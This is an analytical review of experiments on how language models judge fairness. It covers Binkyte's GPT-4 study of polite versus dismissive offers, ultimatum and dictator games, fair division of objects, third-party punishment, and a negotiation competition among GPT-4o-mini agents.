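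Some of the dismissive messages gave a clear reason that was itself insulting. In one, Agent A proposed an equal split and announced that it would take the primary operations, which it called the most complex and critical. Agent B scored the explanation 4 out of 5 but rejected the offer, citing disrespect and a demeaning tone. In another rejection, Agent B objected to the assumption that its role was less important, which polite phrasing would not have removed.

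The reason is also an odd one for an equal split, because under a norm of equity, an agent that does the hardest work and takes only half of the tokens is being generous. Agent B could have accepted on those grounds. Its rejection is consistent with a response to tone, but the message changed the tone, the claim about who matters more and the division of labour at the same time.

Binkyte's experiment can't show whether an empty reason works better than none for GPT-4, because Binkyte combines the two into one level of the same factor. The example given of a vague reason is "I just need them more," which is close to an empty reason, but the instructions for the rudest condition told Agent A to give no justification at all. Langer and colleagues tested the two separately in their copying machine experiment.

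The experiment also did not vary whether the reasons were true. The courteous messages that won acceptance gave only general reasons, which Agent B could not check. In Binkyte's framework, informational fairness depends on truthfulness and transparency for people but on "linguistic clarity and plausibility" for language model agents, so a clear and plausible lie to an agent would count as informationally fair.

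An example used to motivate the study shows how much a clear reason can leave out. Two agents are distributing emergency supplies between two zones after a disaster. One asks for 70 percent of the supplies without explanation, and the other refuses. The first agent then explains that critical cases in its zone have risen by 4 percent overnight, refers to triage priority and offers to discuss a fair balance. This time the other agent agrees. The second message is more informative and considerate, but a 4 percent rise in one zone does not justify a 70 percent share unless the other zone needs much less. The message doesn't mention the other zone's needs, so the responder should ask about them before it agrees.

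### Collaboration and competition

Binkyte's claim that respect matters more in collaboration doesn't fit the decisions on equal splits. Agent B accepted every respectful equal split under both framings. When the proposal was dismissive, it accepted 8 of 10 in the collaborative version and 5 of 10 in the competitive one, so rudeness reduced acceptances more when the agents were competing. But a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in three, which is too often to establish that respect matters more in competition.

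Binkyte bases her claim mainly on two decision trees, one for each framing, which use the split and Agent B's two ratings to predict whether Agent B will accept. A decision tree sorts cases using yes-or-no questions, such as whether Agent A's share is above five. A factor's importance is the proportion of the sorting done by questions about it.

| Factor | Importance in collaboration | Importance in competition |
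|---|---|---|
| Split | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Respect rating | 0.30 | about 0 |
| Explanation rating | about 0 | 0.33 |

Binkyte reports that both trees were right every time. For the collaborative framing, this is impossible if the tree was predicting individual decisions. Agent B accepted three and rejected two of the five respectful 6:4 offers with a clear reason, although all five had identical ratings, so no rule that uses only the split and the ratings can predict all five decisions correctly.

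The trees seem to have worked with the average for each condition instead, which leaves only 12 cases per framing. This assumption reproduces the reported figures. Suppose a condition counts as accepted if Agent B accepted most of its five offers. A common measure of how mixed a group is, the Gini impurity multiplied by the size of the group, comes to

mixture = 2 × accepted × rejected / total

In the collaborative framing, Agent B accepted five conditions and rejected seven, so the mixture is 2 × 5 × 7 / 12, or 5.83. Separating the conditions by whether the split is equal gives a group of four, all accepted, and a group of eight, with one accepted and seven rejected. The mixture in the second group is 2 × 1 × 7 / 8, or 1.75, so this separation removes 70 percent of the original mixture. The remaining 30 percent is credited to the respect rating.

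In the competitive framing, three conditions were accepted and nine were rejected, which gives a mixture of 4.5. All eight conditions with unequal splits were rejected, while three of the four with equal splits were accepted. Separating equal from unequal splits therefore lowers the mixture to 1.5, a reduction of 67 percent. The explanation rating accounts for the remaining 33 percent.

Each of the smaller figures therefore depends on how the tree sorted a single condition. In the collaborative tree, that condition is the 6:4 split with a respectful message and a clear reason. To predict correctly, the tree had to separate it from the same split and tone with a vague reason. Both kinds of message were courteous by design, and the article reports perfect or nearly perfect respect ratings for both, so the tree must have used a small difference between those ratings. It therefore attributed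 to tone a difference between two conditions that Binkyte had designed to differ in their reasons.

In the competitive tree, the condition is a dismissive equal split that Agent B mostly rejected. The respect rating separates it from the other equal splits as well as the explanation rating does, so the program could have used either. If it had used the respect rating, tone would have appeared to matter in both framings. Binkyte lists a public repository for the scripts, which would show which cases the trees used.

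She also fitted logistic regressions, which estimate how each factor changes the odds of acceptance. Unequal splits were associated with fewer acceptances, and higher ratings for respect and explanation with more. The preprint's text gives coefficients for the split of −1.58 in collaboration and −1.82 in competition, but these don't match its full table of results, and the published version repeats them. The raw counts still clearly show that inequality reduced acceptance.

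Even if clear reasons did matter more in competition, the wording of the prompt could be the cause. The competitive instructions mention respect only once, but they require gains to be properly justified and tell Agent B to be reasonable given the explanation and to assess the clarity of the justification.

### How Binkyte interprets the results

Binkyte treats fairness in language model agents as a property of behaviour that an observer can measure from what the agents write and decide. On this view, an agent communicates fairly if its messages follow the norms that people associate with respect and adequate explanation. She takes the ratings and rejections as signs that GPT-4's behaviour is consistent with those norms, but she doesn't argue that GPT-4 feels insulted or believes in justice.

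This reading involves no claims about a model's inner life, and most of the experiment's faults do not affect it. The ratings are good evidence that GPT-4 can tell a respectful message from a dismissive one when asked. Agent B evidently distinguished respect from explanation, since it gave respectful messages high scores for respect even when their reasons were vague, and gave dismissive messages high scores for explanation when they included a clear reason.

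However, a model may recognise that a message is rude without letting that determine its decision. The claim that tone determined the decision needs the same evidence as any other interpretation, because instructing the model to assess tone may change the behaviour being studied.

Binkyte proposes scoring each agent by averaging its ratings for respect and explanation in each interaction. A proposer who gets 5 for one and 1 for the other scores 3, regardless of which is higher. The score doesn't take into account how the tokens were divided, so an agent can score well while keeping most of them. She suggests combining the score with separate measures of outcomes and procedures, which would reveal such cases.

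She calls the study a proof of concept and acknowledges that the agents met once, with no memory, no chance to adapt and no long-term incentives. She also notes that the concepts she adapted were developed for people, who have subjective perceptions, and that her adaptation leaves out agency, accountability and social power. She thinks the relation between manner and the fairness of the split needs more extensive experiments. She doesn't list the instruction to assess tone or the reliance on a single model among the limitations.

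### Tests with newer models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment with a newer model. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) cites the experiment only as related work and describes the experiment's subject as "intersectional" fairness, which usually refers to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

The closest recent test of politeness between agents found almost no effect. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents based on a DeepSeek model play Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify and vote out the werewolves hidden among them. The software records the content of each statement separately from its wording, so the researchers could rewrite one player's statements in a blunt or friendly style, check that the content was still the same,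 and replay that day of the game from a saved point. A blunt player might say "vote to execute P2 today" and a friendly one would begin with "let's stick together on this one", but both would give the same reason.

They also replayed each day with the original wording to see how much the agents' decisions varied by chance. Even then, 16 percent of the other players' votes changed. Blunt wording changed 1.0 percentage point more votes than this, and friendly wording 1.4 points fewer, both within the range of chance. Neither style changed the size of the shifts in the players' trust ratings by more than 0.01 points on a ten-point scale.

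In a further analysis, friendly wording slightly lowered the villagers' trust in the speaker, by 0.08 points. This is consistent with the villagers finding friendliness suspicious, but Li and colleagues treat the analysis as exploratory and made many other comparisons.

Their result is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models generally reward good manners. It doesn't contradict Binkyte's finding about rude equal splits, because a blunt statement is much milder than "End of discussion". The Werewolf players also had no tokens to divide, and they rated one another's reliability, whereas Agent B rated its partner's manners. The rewriting was imperfect. Two researchers checked a small sample, and both considered the meaning intact in 11 of 13 friendly versions and 7 of 10 blunt ones.

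Other changes in wording can affect how models bargain without changing the fairness of an offer. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) kept the rules of an ultimatum game the same but changed the language the models played in. Results differed statistically significantly between several pairs of languages, including English and Gujarati. The choice of language doesn't affect who deserves what, so a model that responds differently to a reworded message isn't necessarily responding to respect.

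*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) separated polite words from actions that involved a sacrifice. The researchers used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. They told two copies of the same model how the previous round had ended. Each copy could apologise in up to 30 words and, in one experiment, take over part of the other's penalty as compensation. Each then saw what the other had done and chose whether to cooperate.

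The models' words were a poor guide to their next moves. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its opponent had exploited it, but kept defecting even when the opponent cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even when both players had cooperated. When one player had defected against a cooperator, apologies with compensation led to mutual cooperation between copies of GPT-5.5 and between copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not between copies of Claude or Mistral.

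These results show what happens after an apology, but not necessarily what the apology causes. Ufeoshi and colleagues fixed the outcome of the previous round but let the models decide whether to apologise and how much to pay. A model inclined to cooperate may be more likely both to apologise and to pay more. Binkyte assigned the tone and the reasons to Agent A, so her design, despite its faults, is better suited to testing how a message affects the agent that receives it.

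## Do models hold to a fairness standard when nobody is polite or rude?

In Binkyte's experiment, GPT-4 rejected nearly every unequal split, but each came in a message with a particular tone. Other researchers have given models only the numbers. A model with its own fairness standard should change its answer when the shares change, but not when only something unrelated to fairness changes.

### The smallest share a model will accept

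Araujo and Uhlig asked their six models for the lowest share of $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 that a responder should accept. The proposer was "someone" or another AI model, and the model being tested either played for itself or advised a person. They ran each combination 50 or 100 times, started a fresh conversation every time and discarded incomplete answers. The prompts contained no greeting, apology or reason for the split.

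In this table, the last three columns come from a regression and show the change in percentage points.

| Model | Average minimum share | Stake ten times larger | Proposer is a person, not an AI | Model advises a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 0.0 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | +2.7 | −14.9 | −9.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8% | −5.8 | −2.8 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 16.5% | −5.6 | +6.5 | −11.4 |
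| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.3% | −2.0 | +12.8 | +29.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.7% | +0.4 | +1.7 | −3.3 |

GPT-5 mini and Mistral 7B had average minimums at opposite ends of the range, and neither average changed much across conditions. GPT-5 mini's was about 1 percent or less, which is close to pure payoff maximisation. Mistral's was between about 41 and 50 percent, although its individual answers varied a lot. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a minimum of 46.7 percent corresponds to an α of about 7, while the highest value they assumed for people was 4.

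Gemma's average minimum fell from about 20 percent of the stake at $10 to about 3 percent at $10,000. Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives the same minimum share, α/(1 + 2α), for any sum, so α would have to fall from about 0.35 to 0.03 to fit Gemma's answers. Gemma may still have a fairness standard. Rejecting an offer just below its minimum would mean giving up about $2 when the stake is $10 and about $310 when it is $10,000, and a responder that cared about both fairness and money could reasonably settle for a smaller share of a larger sum.

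The way the two Llama models reacted to the players' identity is harder to defend. The smaller model usually asked for at least half if a person was involved. If both players were AI models, its minimum was about 23 percent at $10 and fell to zero as the stake grew. The larger model did the reverse. Between two AI models, its minimum rose from about 2 percent at $10 to 53 percent at $10,000, according to the most detailed regression in the paper. If either player was a person, its minimum started at about 7 percent and fell to zero. The larger model's overall average of 10 percent therefore combines near-total acceptance in some cases with a demand for about half in others.

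An AI arguably has less claim to money than a person because it has less use for it. That would justify treating the two kinds of player differently, but it wouldn't explain why two models from the same company moved in opposite directions.

Part of the effect of advising a person may come from the wording. Araujo and Uhlig asked a model playing for itself for the lowest share "that you would accept", and a model advising a person for the lowest share "that I should accept". The first wording calls for a prediction and the second for a recommendation, so the answers could differ even if it made no difference who the responder was.

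A model may also accept offers below the minimum it states. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' choices in games with what their separately measured preferences predict, including their preferences about inequality. In every game, each model's choices earned it more than those preferences predicted. Mistral might therefore accept a real offer of 40 percent, despite its stated minimum. Corazzini and colleagues avoided this problem by making offers and finding the lowest one that a model accepted more than half of the time, but they tested only two models, Alibaba's Qwen and an older and smaller version of Gemma.

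Taken at face value, the averages imply that five of the six models would accept Agent A's offer of four tokens out of ten, but GPT-4 rejected 37 of 40 such offers in Binkyte's experiment. These results are compatible because Binkyte didn't tell GPT-4 that it would lose anything by rejecting an offer, and because models from the same company can behave very differently. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, with the options labeled by neutral letters. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4o mini cooperated 50 percent of the time, GPT-5 mini 6 percent and GPT-5 nano 1.5 percent. Google's models became more cooperative over the same period.

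Affonso also found that Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent in ultimatum games, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. The strongest models played each combination only once, so their individual figures are imprecise. But the differences between companies and generations are large enough that a threshold measured on one model is weak evidence of another model's threshold.

### Fairness in the models' explanations

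Araujo and Uhlig also had the same models play as proposers and asked for a rationale with each offer. Llama 3.3 offered about 92 percent of the money when it played for itself against another AI, but recommended giving about 20 percent when it advised a person. Araujo and Uhlig note that many models moved away from equal splits when the stake or the opponent changed, but still appealed to fairness in their rationales. Mistral once recommended keeping $1 and giving away $9 and described this as "a fair proposition".

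If a model uses "fair" for both 50 percent and 90 percent, we can't tell from the word which standard it applied, if any. Some technical terms were equally unreliable. A few rationales described the ultimatum game as zero-sum, although both players lose if the responder rejects, and others included advice to play tit-for-tat in a game with only one round.

When the models mentioned fairness, they usually presented it as a way to get the offer accepted. They treated rejection as the main danger and gave more away to avoid it. In the abstract of the revised paper, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the apparently altruistic offers reflect the risk of rejection.

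This is a plausible description of the rationales, but the offers were often far larger than the risk could justify. When Llama 3.3 played for itself against another AI with $10 at stake, it offered about 92 percent, although the least it would accept in that situation was about 2 percent. Araujo and Uhlig used each model's minimum to estimate what another AI would accept. By that measure, Llama 3.3 gave up 96 percent of what it could have kept when it played for itself against an AI.

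The dictator game is a better test of the explanation because it removes the risk of rejection. The other player has to take whatever the proposer gives, so a proposer who is generous only to avoid rejection should give less. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tried both games with ten models, and only five offered more when the responder could reject. Fear of rejection may explain the generosity of some models, but apparently not of the other five. Four of Araujo and Uhlig's six models became less generous at higher stakes, but only one of Polachek and colleagues' ten steadily lowered its ultimatum offers as the stakes rose, so that pattern doesn't seem to be general either.

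Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training for politeness made some models too generous, but they didn't test this by comparing a model with a version that had not gone through such training. GPT-5 mini had gone through it and still offered only 7.5 percent on average. Most responders set low minimums, but this is not clear evidence either way, because someone who wants money and someone who wants to be agreeable would both ask for little.

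### Judging a share of the treasure

The obvious fair way to divide money is equally. Objects are harder to divide fairly because people value them differently, and theorists have proposed several standards for doing so. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested which of these standards language models apply. They told each model that it was one of four pirates dividing ten objects and asked whether it found its share acceptable.

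In one prompt, the whole treasure is worth $241 to the pirate. The pirate gets a jacket and a barrel of rum, together worth $58, and values the other three bundles at $17, $73 and $93.

An allocation is proportional if each person gets at least an equal fraction of the total, by their own valuation. A quarter of $241 is $60.25, so this pirate's share falls just short. An allocation is envy-free if nobody values another person's bundle more than their own. This pirate values two other bundles more, so the allocation is not envy-free either.

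Envy-freeness is the stricter standard. If no other bundle is worth more than yours, then yours is worth at least the average of the four, which is a quarter of the total. But a pirate can have more than a quarter and still envy another. If the four bundles were worth $70, $17, $61 and $93, a quarter of the total would be $60.25, and the pirate with $70 would still envy the pirate with $93.

When objects can't be cut up, often no allocation meets either standard, so theorists also use looser ones. An allocation is envy-free up to one good if nobody would envy another person's bundle after one object was removed from it. The pirate with $58 has no complaint by this standard, because the $93 bundle is worth only $53 without its diamond, and the $73 bundle is worth only $25 without its silver brick.

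For two agents dividing ten identical tokens, proportionality and envy-freeness both require five each. A 6:4 split fails even the looser version of envy-freeness, because Agent A would still have five tokens to Agent B's four after losing one.

Han and colleagues compared seven models with 150 people, mostly from the United States and Canada, who had answered the same questions in 2024. Each model answered about 1,500 questions, in the same order as the people and with the same information. The table gives the percentage of allocations that each accepted.

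| Respondent | Saw only own bundle | Saw all bundles | Asked if share is acceptable | Asked to keep or swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 86 | 73 | 31 |
| Phi-4 14B | 36 | 69 | 63 | 26 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4 | 43 | 42 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 45 | 43 | 27 |
| DeepSeek 70B | 77 | 73 | 58 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33 | 14 | 25 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 19 | 28 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33 | 19 | 30 | 26 |

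The first two columns cover the same three kinds of allocation, so comparing them shows the effect of seeing what the others got. In the last column, keeping one's own bundle counts as accepting it.

Most of the models were much stricter than people. When all the bundles were visible, people accepted 86 percent of these shares, while GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest of the seven models, accepted 19 percent. The models ranked the standards in roughly the same order as people did, but they accepted envy-free allocations more often than people did and allocations that met only looser standards much less often. The models with the most advanced reasoning almost never accepted an allocation that met only one of the looser standards, while people accepted about half of these.

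DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra also accepted fewer shares when they could see the other bundles. Their own shares hadn't changed in size, so they must have been responding to how those shares compared with the others. This is good evidence that these models' decisions depend on the distribution as well as their own payoff, at least when a prompt asks for a judgement.

However, a pirate who finds a share unacceptable still keeps it, whereas a responder who rejects an ultimatum offer loses the money. A model could therefore judge shares strictly here and still accept very low offers in the ultimatum game, just as people can consider a split unfair and take it anyway.

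The question about swapping is less useful as a test of fairness because self-interest and envy-freeness predict the same answer. A pirate who cared only about personal gain would keep a bundle exactly when no other bundle was worth more, which is also when the pirate has nothing to envy.

The swaps the models chose do suggest self-interest. In one version, they could see how much each pirate valued each bundle. All the models took more than 80 percent of the opportunities for a swap that would leave neither side worse off, while people took fewer than half. A substantial fraction of people also made swaps that benefited the other pirate but left themselves worse off, which most of the models never did. Phi-4 and the two Gemini models were more likely than people to make swaps that benefited only themselves.

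### How the question changes the standard

Han and colleagues found that models approved fewer shares when the question used the word "fair" instead of "acceptable", though the drop was smaller for the advanced reasoning models. The drop may reflect the difference in meaning rather than confusion, since a share can be acceptable without being fair. The models also approved fewer shares when the question was about the "allocation" rather than "your share". That could be a sensible response too, since an allocation includes what the other pirates got.

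The researchers examined the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek 70B and Phi-4 to find out which standard the models used. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each answer with the main criterion behind it, and a second model mostly agreed with the labels.

When the models saw only their own bundle, they relied on proportionality in 75 to 100 percent of their answers, which is natural because they couldn't check for envy without seeing the other bundles. When they saw all the bundles and had to decide whether to swap, they considered only their own payoff in 65 to 97 percent of their answers, unless the allocation was envy-free. If the allocation was envy-free, they usually cited envy-freeness regardless of the question.

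Han and colleagues argue that it makes sense to use different criteria for judging a share and deciding whether to trade it, because these are different decisions. They don't take the difference as proof that the models have no standard and merely react to phrasing. If phrasing were responsible, other changes to the text should have mattered as well. The researchers replaced the pirates with siblings, competitors or refugees, and the treasure with a reward or disaster supplies. They also told models that they were generous or selfish. These changes affected some models' verdicts on some kinds of allocation, but didn't consistently make the models stricter or more lenient.

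The reply is convincing about the two decisions, especially because a model told to be selfish did not reliably reject more. Such an instruction would normally have a strong effect on a model that did whatever the prompt suggested.

But the criterion also changed when the decision stayed the same. When asked whether their share was acceptable, the models used proportionality in 28 to 47 percent of their answers if they knew only their own values. If they also knew how much the other pirates valued the bundles, they switched to envy-freeness, which they used in 56 to 95 percent of their answers. They didn't need this extra information to judge envy, because a pirate compares the bundles using only its own values.

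One simple explanation is that the models used whichever standard was easier to check with the numbers in the prompt. The printed example with private values gives the total value of the treasure, so a model only has to divide by four to check for proportionality. The example with public values omits the total but lists the values of the bundles side by side, which makes envy easier to check. If so, an agent that proposes a split could influence which standard a model uses by choosing which figures to mention, without being polite or giving a reason.

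The pirate questions have two further limits. Nobody chose the allocation, so the models had no proposer whose intentions or manners they could judge. Han and colleagues also did not test need or merit as fairness standards. A model might accept a split of six tokens to four because Agent A does 60 percent of the work, and these questions would not detect that reason.

### Dividing goods between other people

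Models behave differently again when they decide what other people get. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models to find the fairest way to allocate a few objects. One of their examples has two people and three objects:

| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to person 1 | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Value to person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |

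Giving each object to whoever values it most produces the highest total, 120, but person 1 gets 80 of it and person 2 only 40. Giving object 3 to person 1 and object 1 to person 2, and throwing object 2 away, makes them equally well off at 35 each.

In an earlier study with similar problems, people often preferred outcomes that minimised inequality, but the models rarely produced such an outcome unless it was also envy-free. Yet when Hosseini and Khanna gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a list of allocations and asked for the fairest, both models consistently chose equal outcomes. The models may therefore have preferred equal allocations but struggled to find them. A responder in the ultimatum game only has to judge an offer, so choosing from a list is closer to the responder's task.

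When the researchers made the model one of the recipients, all four models' answers changed, while people's answers showed no statistically significant change. Similarly, in the ultimatum game, the lowest offer several models would accept depended on whether they were playing for themselves.

A larger test suggests that equality is not the standard models follow. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro allocate objects "fairly" in thousands of randomly generated problems. The researchers measured envy by removing the best object from the other person's bundle and calculating how close each person came to having as much as what remained. A score of 100 percent means the allocation is envy-free up to one good.

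| Method | Average envy score | Share of highest possible total value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 94% |
| Standard fair-division algorithm | 100% | 86% |

The algorithm met the fairness standard every time and still achieved 86 percent of the highest possible total. The models' totals were six to eight points higher, but they did far worse on envy. Results were similar whether they were dividing heirlooms between siblings or machines between teams. When Cookson and colleagues defined the standard as a purely mathematical goal and left out the word "fair", GPT-4o and Gemini no longer sacrificed it in the difficult cases, but Claude still tended to favour the total. When the word was included, the models seem to have applied other ideas of fairness that conflicted with the definition.

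A responder that prefers the highest total has no reason to reject an ultimatum offer, because the two shares add up to the same sum if it accepts and to nothing if it rejects. It would accept 9:1 as readily as 5:5, for a reason unrelated to politeness or its own gain.

### Paying to punish an unfair split

Someone who rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game may be defending fairness or getting back at the proposer. Economists separate the two motives with a third-party punishment game, in which an observer who has lost nothing can pay to punish an unfair division between two other players.

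*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used this game to compare 1,159 people with GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, collecting 796,100 decisions in total. In each round, one player divided 30 points with another, and the split ranged from 15:15 to 20:10. The observer had 10 points and could spend between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero, without changing the other player's share.

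If observers weigh fairness against money, they should punish more as the split becomes less equal and less as punishment becomes more expensive. People did both. The models punished more often than people, and their punishment rates rose sharply between 15:15 and 16:14, then stayed high and changed little up to 20:10. The models seem to have applied a rule that any inequality deserves punishment, regardless of its size.

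Liu and colleagues didn't test any split more unequal than 20:10, which still gives the second player a third of the points. Punishment was also nearly certain at 16:14, so it had little room to increase. The results show that the models are intolerant of small inequalities, but not whether a model would treat 29:1 as worse than 16:14 if it could express the difference, for example by choosing how much to punish.

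Punishment in this game doesn't narrow the gap between the two players. A 16:14 split leaves a gap of 2 points, but if the observer punishes, the divider has nothing and the other player still has 14, so the gap grows to 14. After a 20:10 split, the gap is 10 points whether or not the observer punishes. A model that acted to minimise the gap would never pay to punish, so the models' behaviour looks more like norm enforcement than inequality aversion in Fehr and Schmidt's sense.

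The cost of punishment generally affected the models less than it affected people. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded to it more than DeepSeek-V3 did. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment cost more, which is hard to reconcile with weighing fairness against cost. The points were worth nothing to the models, whereas people earned real money for them, though only a hundredth of a yuan per point.

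*Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a very similar game to compare five models with 54 people, though the study was mainly about how unequal policies affect cooperation. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 punished unfair splits but not fair ones, and the cost of punishing influenced them somewhat. DeepSeek-V3 punished nearly all unfair splits and largely ignored the cost. Llama 3 8B often punished, but with less regard for how unfair the split was. Qwen 2.5 7B rarely punished.

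The studies agree about DeepSeek-V3 but not about GPT-3.5. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o behaved more like people than the other models did, while Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was the least humanlike of the four models they tested. Unfamiliarity with the game is unlikely to explain the difference, since two researchers worked on both studies. However, the prompts gave the agents different personalities, and the model versions may have differed.

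Both studies gave every agent an age, a gender and a set of psychological traits, which may have added variety that the models would not have shown otherwise. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), GPT-4o agents without such descriptions punished unfairness 100 percent of the time, even at a setting that makes answers more random.

How much models punish also depends on what researchers ask them to do. In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues had people and models rate their emotions after seeing the split and before deciding. Without the ratings, people punished less, and punishment by GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 fell even more. Liu and colleagues see this as evidence that something like emotion guides the models' decisions. A demand effect would produce the same result, because asking participants how they feel about a split suggests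 that there is something to be upset about. Agent B's evaluation card in Binkyte's experiment may have had a similar effect.

### Which models have a standard?

Nearly all of these models distinguish equal from unequal splits even when the offer is neither polite nor rude, and several do so more sharply than people. This shows that they respond to the division itself, but not that they have a fairness standard. GPT-5 mini also decides based only on the division, yet the minimum it accepts is almost zero.

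Mistral 7B comes closest to a stable standard for its own share. Its average stated minimum stayed near half regardless of who was playing or how much money was involved. However, it is a small, older model, and a stated minimum may not match what it would accept in play. The two Llama models' minimums depended so much on who was playing that crediting either with a single standard would be misleading. Gemma and DeepSeek's 32B model are in between, since some of their variation could come from a reasonable trade-off between fairness and money.

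Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra have the most consistent standard for judging allocations. They accepted about the same proportion of allocations whether the question was about accepting their share or swapping it, and they rejected most shares that were worth less to them than someone else's. Nobody has published a test of whether either model would give up money to uphold that standard.

DeepSeek-R1 was strict in both kinds of test that included it. It accepted only 14 percent of the pirates' shares when it could see all the bundles, and it usually paid to punish a division as mild as 16:14. Araujo and Uhlig tested a smaller model trained to imitate R1, and the smallest share that model would accept for itself averaged 16.5 percent. If the two models behave alike, R1 would punish a stranger for keeping 16 points out of 30, yet accept less than a fifth of the money when it received the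 unfair offer itself. People also apply different standards to themselves and to others, but a difference this large suggests that how strict the model appears depends largely on the role and options the prompt gives it, including an option called "punish".

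## Does a warm manner win better terms from a model in negotiation?

Unlike players in the ultimatum game, negotiators exchange offers until one side accepts or walks away, so a friendly manner can matter in more ways. It may help the two sides reach a deal, leave the other side more satisfied, or persuade the other side to accept worse terms. Only the last of these would mean that courtesy had produced an unequal outcome. For example, a pleasant salesperson may close more sales than a rude one without getting a higher price for any of them.

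### A competition between negotiating agents

In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), 278 entrants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators, and the resulting agents bargained with one another 180,098 times. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so agents in the same role differed only in their instructions. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final round, 197 agents bargained over the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract.

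In the two price negotiations, every dollar one side gained came from the other. The contracts covered several issues, so both sides could gain by conceding on the issues that mattered less to them.

GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, rated the warmth of each entrant's instructions from 0 to 100. Warmth meant being friendly and sympathetic and showing an understanding of the other side's needs and interests. The model separately rated dominance, which included advice on making opening offers and answering counteroffers. One of the researchers rated a fifth of the instructions by hand, and these ratings agreed well with the model's.

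Warmer agents reached more deals in all four negotiations. In the final round, 50 extra points of warmth were associated with about 1.6 times the odds of a deal. That is the difference between reaching a deal two times in three and about three times in four.

This table shows how the other results changed with 50 extra points of warmth, for agents with the same dominance rating. The figures are approximate because the published coefficients are rounded.

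| Negotiation | Agent's gain, all negotiations | Agent's gain, deals only | Other side's satisfaction, all negotiations | Other side's satisfaction, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +$6 | −$6 | +0.5 | +0.02 |
| Chair | +$3 | −$1 | +0.25 | +0.01 |
| Employment | +112 points | −33 points | +0.5 | +0.005 |
| Rental | +226 points | −90 points | +0.5 | +0.015 |

Warm agents earned more overall because they reached a deal more often. An agent that didn't agree on a price gained nothing, and one that didn't agree on a contract got 500 points out of a possible 3,500. When they reached a deal, warm agents earned less than cold ones. The difference was about 12 percent of the average gain for the table, 3 percent for the rental contract and less than 2 percent for the employment contract. For the chair, it was small enough to be chance.

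The satisfaction scores come from a questionnaire that psychologists developed for human negotiators. The agent on the other side filled it in, rating the fairness of the negotiation, the relationship, the outcome and the process. These agents gave warm partners higher scores, almost entirely because they reached more deals with them. In the chair negotiation, the average score after a deal was about 5.7, however warm the partner was. The overall average was 4.96 and 68 percent of negotiations ended in a deal, so the average without a deal must have been about 3.4.

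The scores after a deal barely varied, although the prices varied widely, so a GPT-4o-mini agent that paid far too much for a chair apparently reported about as much satisfaction as one that got a bargain. Vaccaro and colleagues checked the questionnaire by having a model read transcripts of negotiations involving people and guess how those people had rated them. The guesses correlated with the real ratings at a respectable 0.58. But this check doesn't show that the scores can distinguish a fair deal from an unfair one, or a courteous partner from a curt one who also agreed to a deal.

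### Why warm agents earned less per deal

The lower earnings per deal don't prove that warmth costs money, because warm and cold agents completed different sets of deals. Suppose a cold agent reaches six deals in ten negotiations and gains $40 from each. A warm agent reaches the same six deals on the same terms, plus two difficult ones worth $20 each. The warm agent earns more in total ($280 rather than $240) but less per deal ($35 rather than $40).

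Comparing average gains from completed deals can also hide a benefit of warmth. If the warm agent had gained $43 from each of the six easier deals, its average would still have been only $37.25. Warmth would then have won better terms in every deal where the two agents can be compared directly, but the average would suggest the opposite.

Warm agents may also have made bigger concessions. One entry, "Mr. Nice Guy", scored 95 for warmth and 20 for dominance. It was instructed to thank the other side in every second message or so, but also to act as though its own gain didn't matter and to offer whatever would help the other side most, such as building a website for free.

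In a negotiation that Vaccaro and colleagues print, Mr. Nice Guy tried to sell a chair for $100. The buyer replied that a local store had a similar chair for $120 and asked for a price closer to that, which would have meant paying more than $100. Mr. Nice Guy came down to $90, then $85, and finally accepted $80 "as a gesture of goodwill". The buyer was courteous throughout, but the seller's instructions, which are not in the transcript, explain the 20 percent discount at least as well as the buyer's courtesy and bad argument do.

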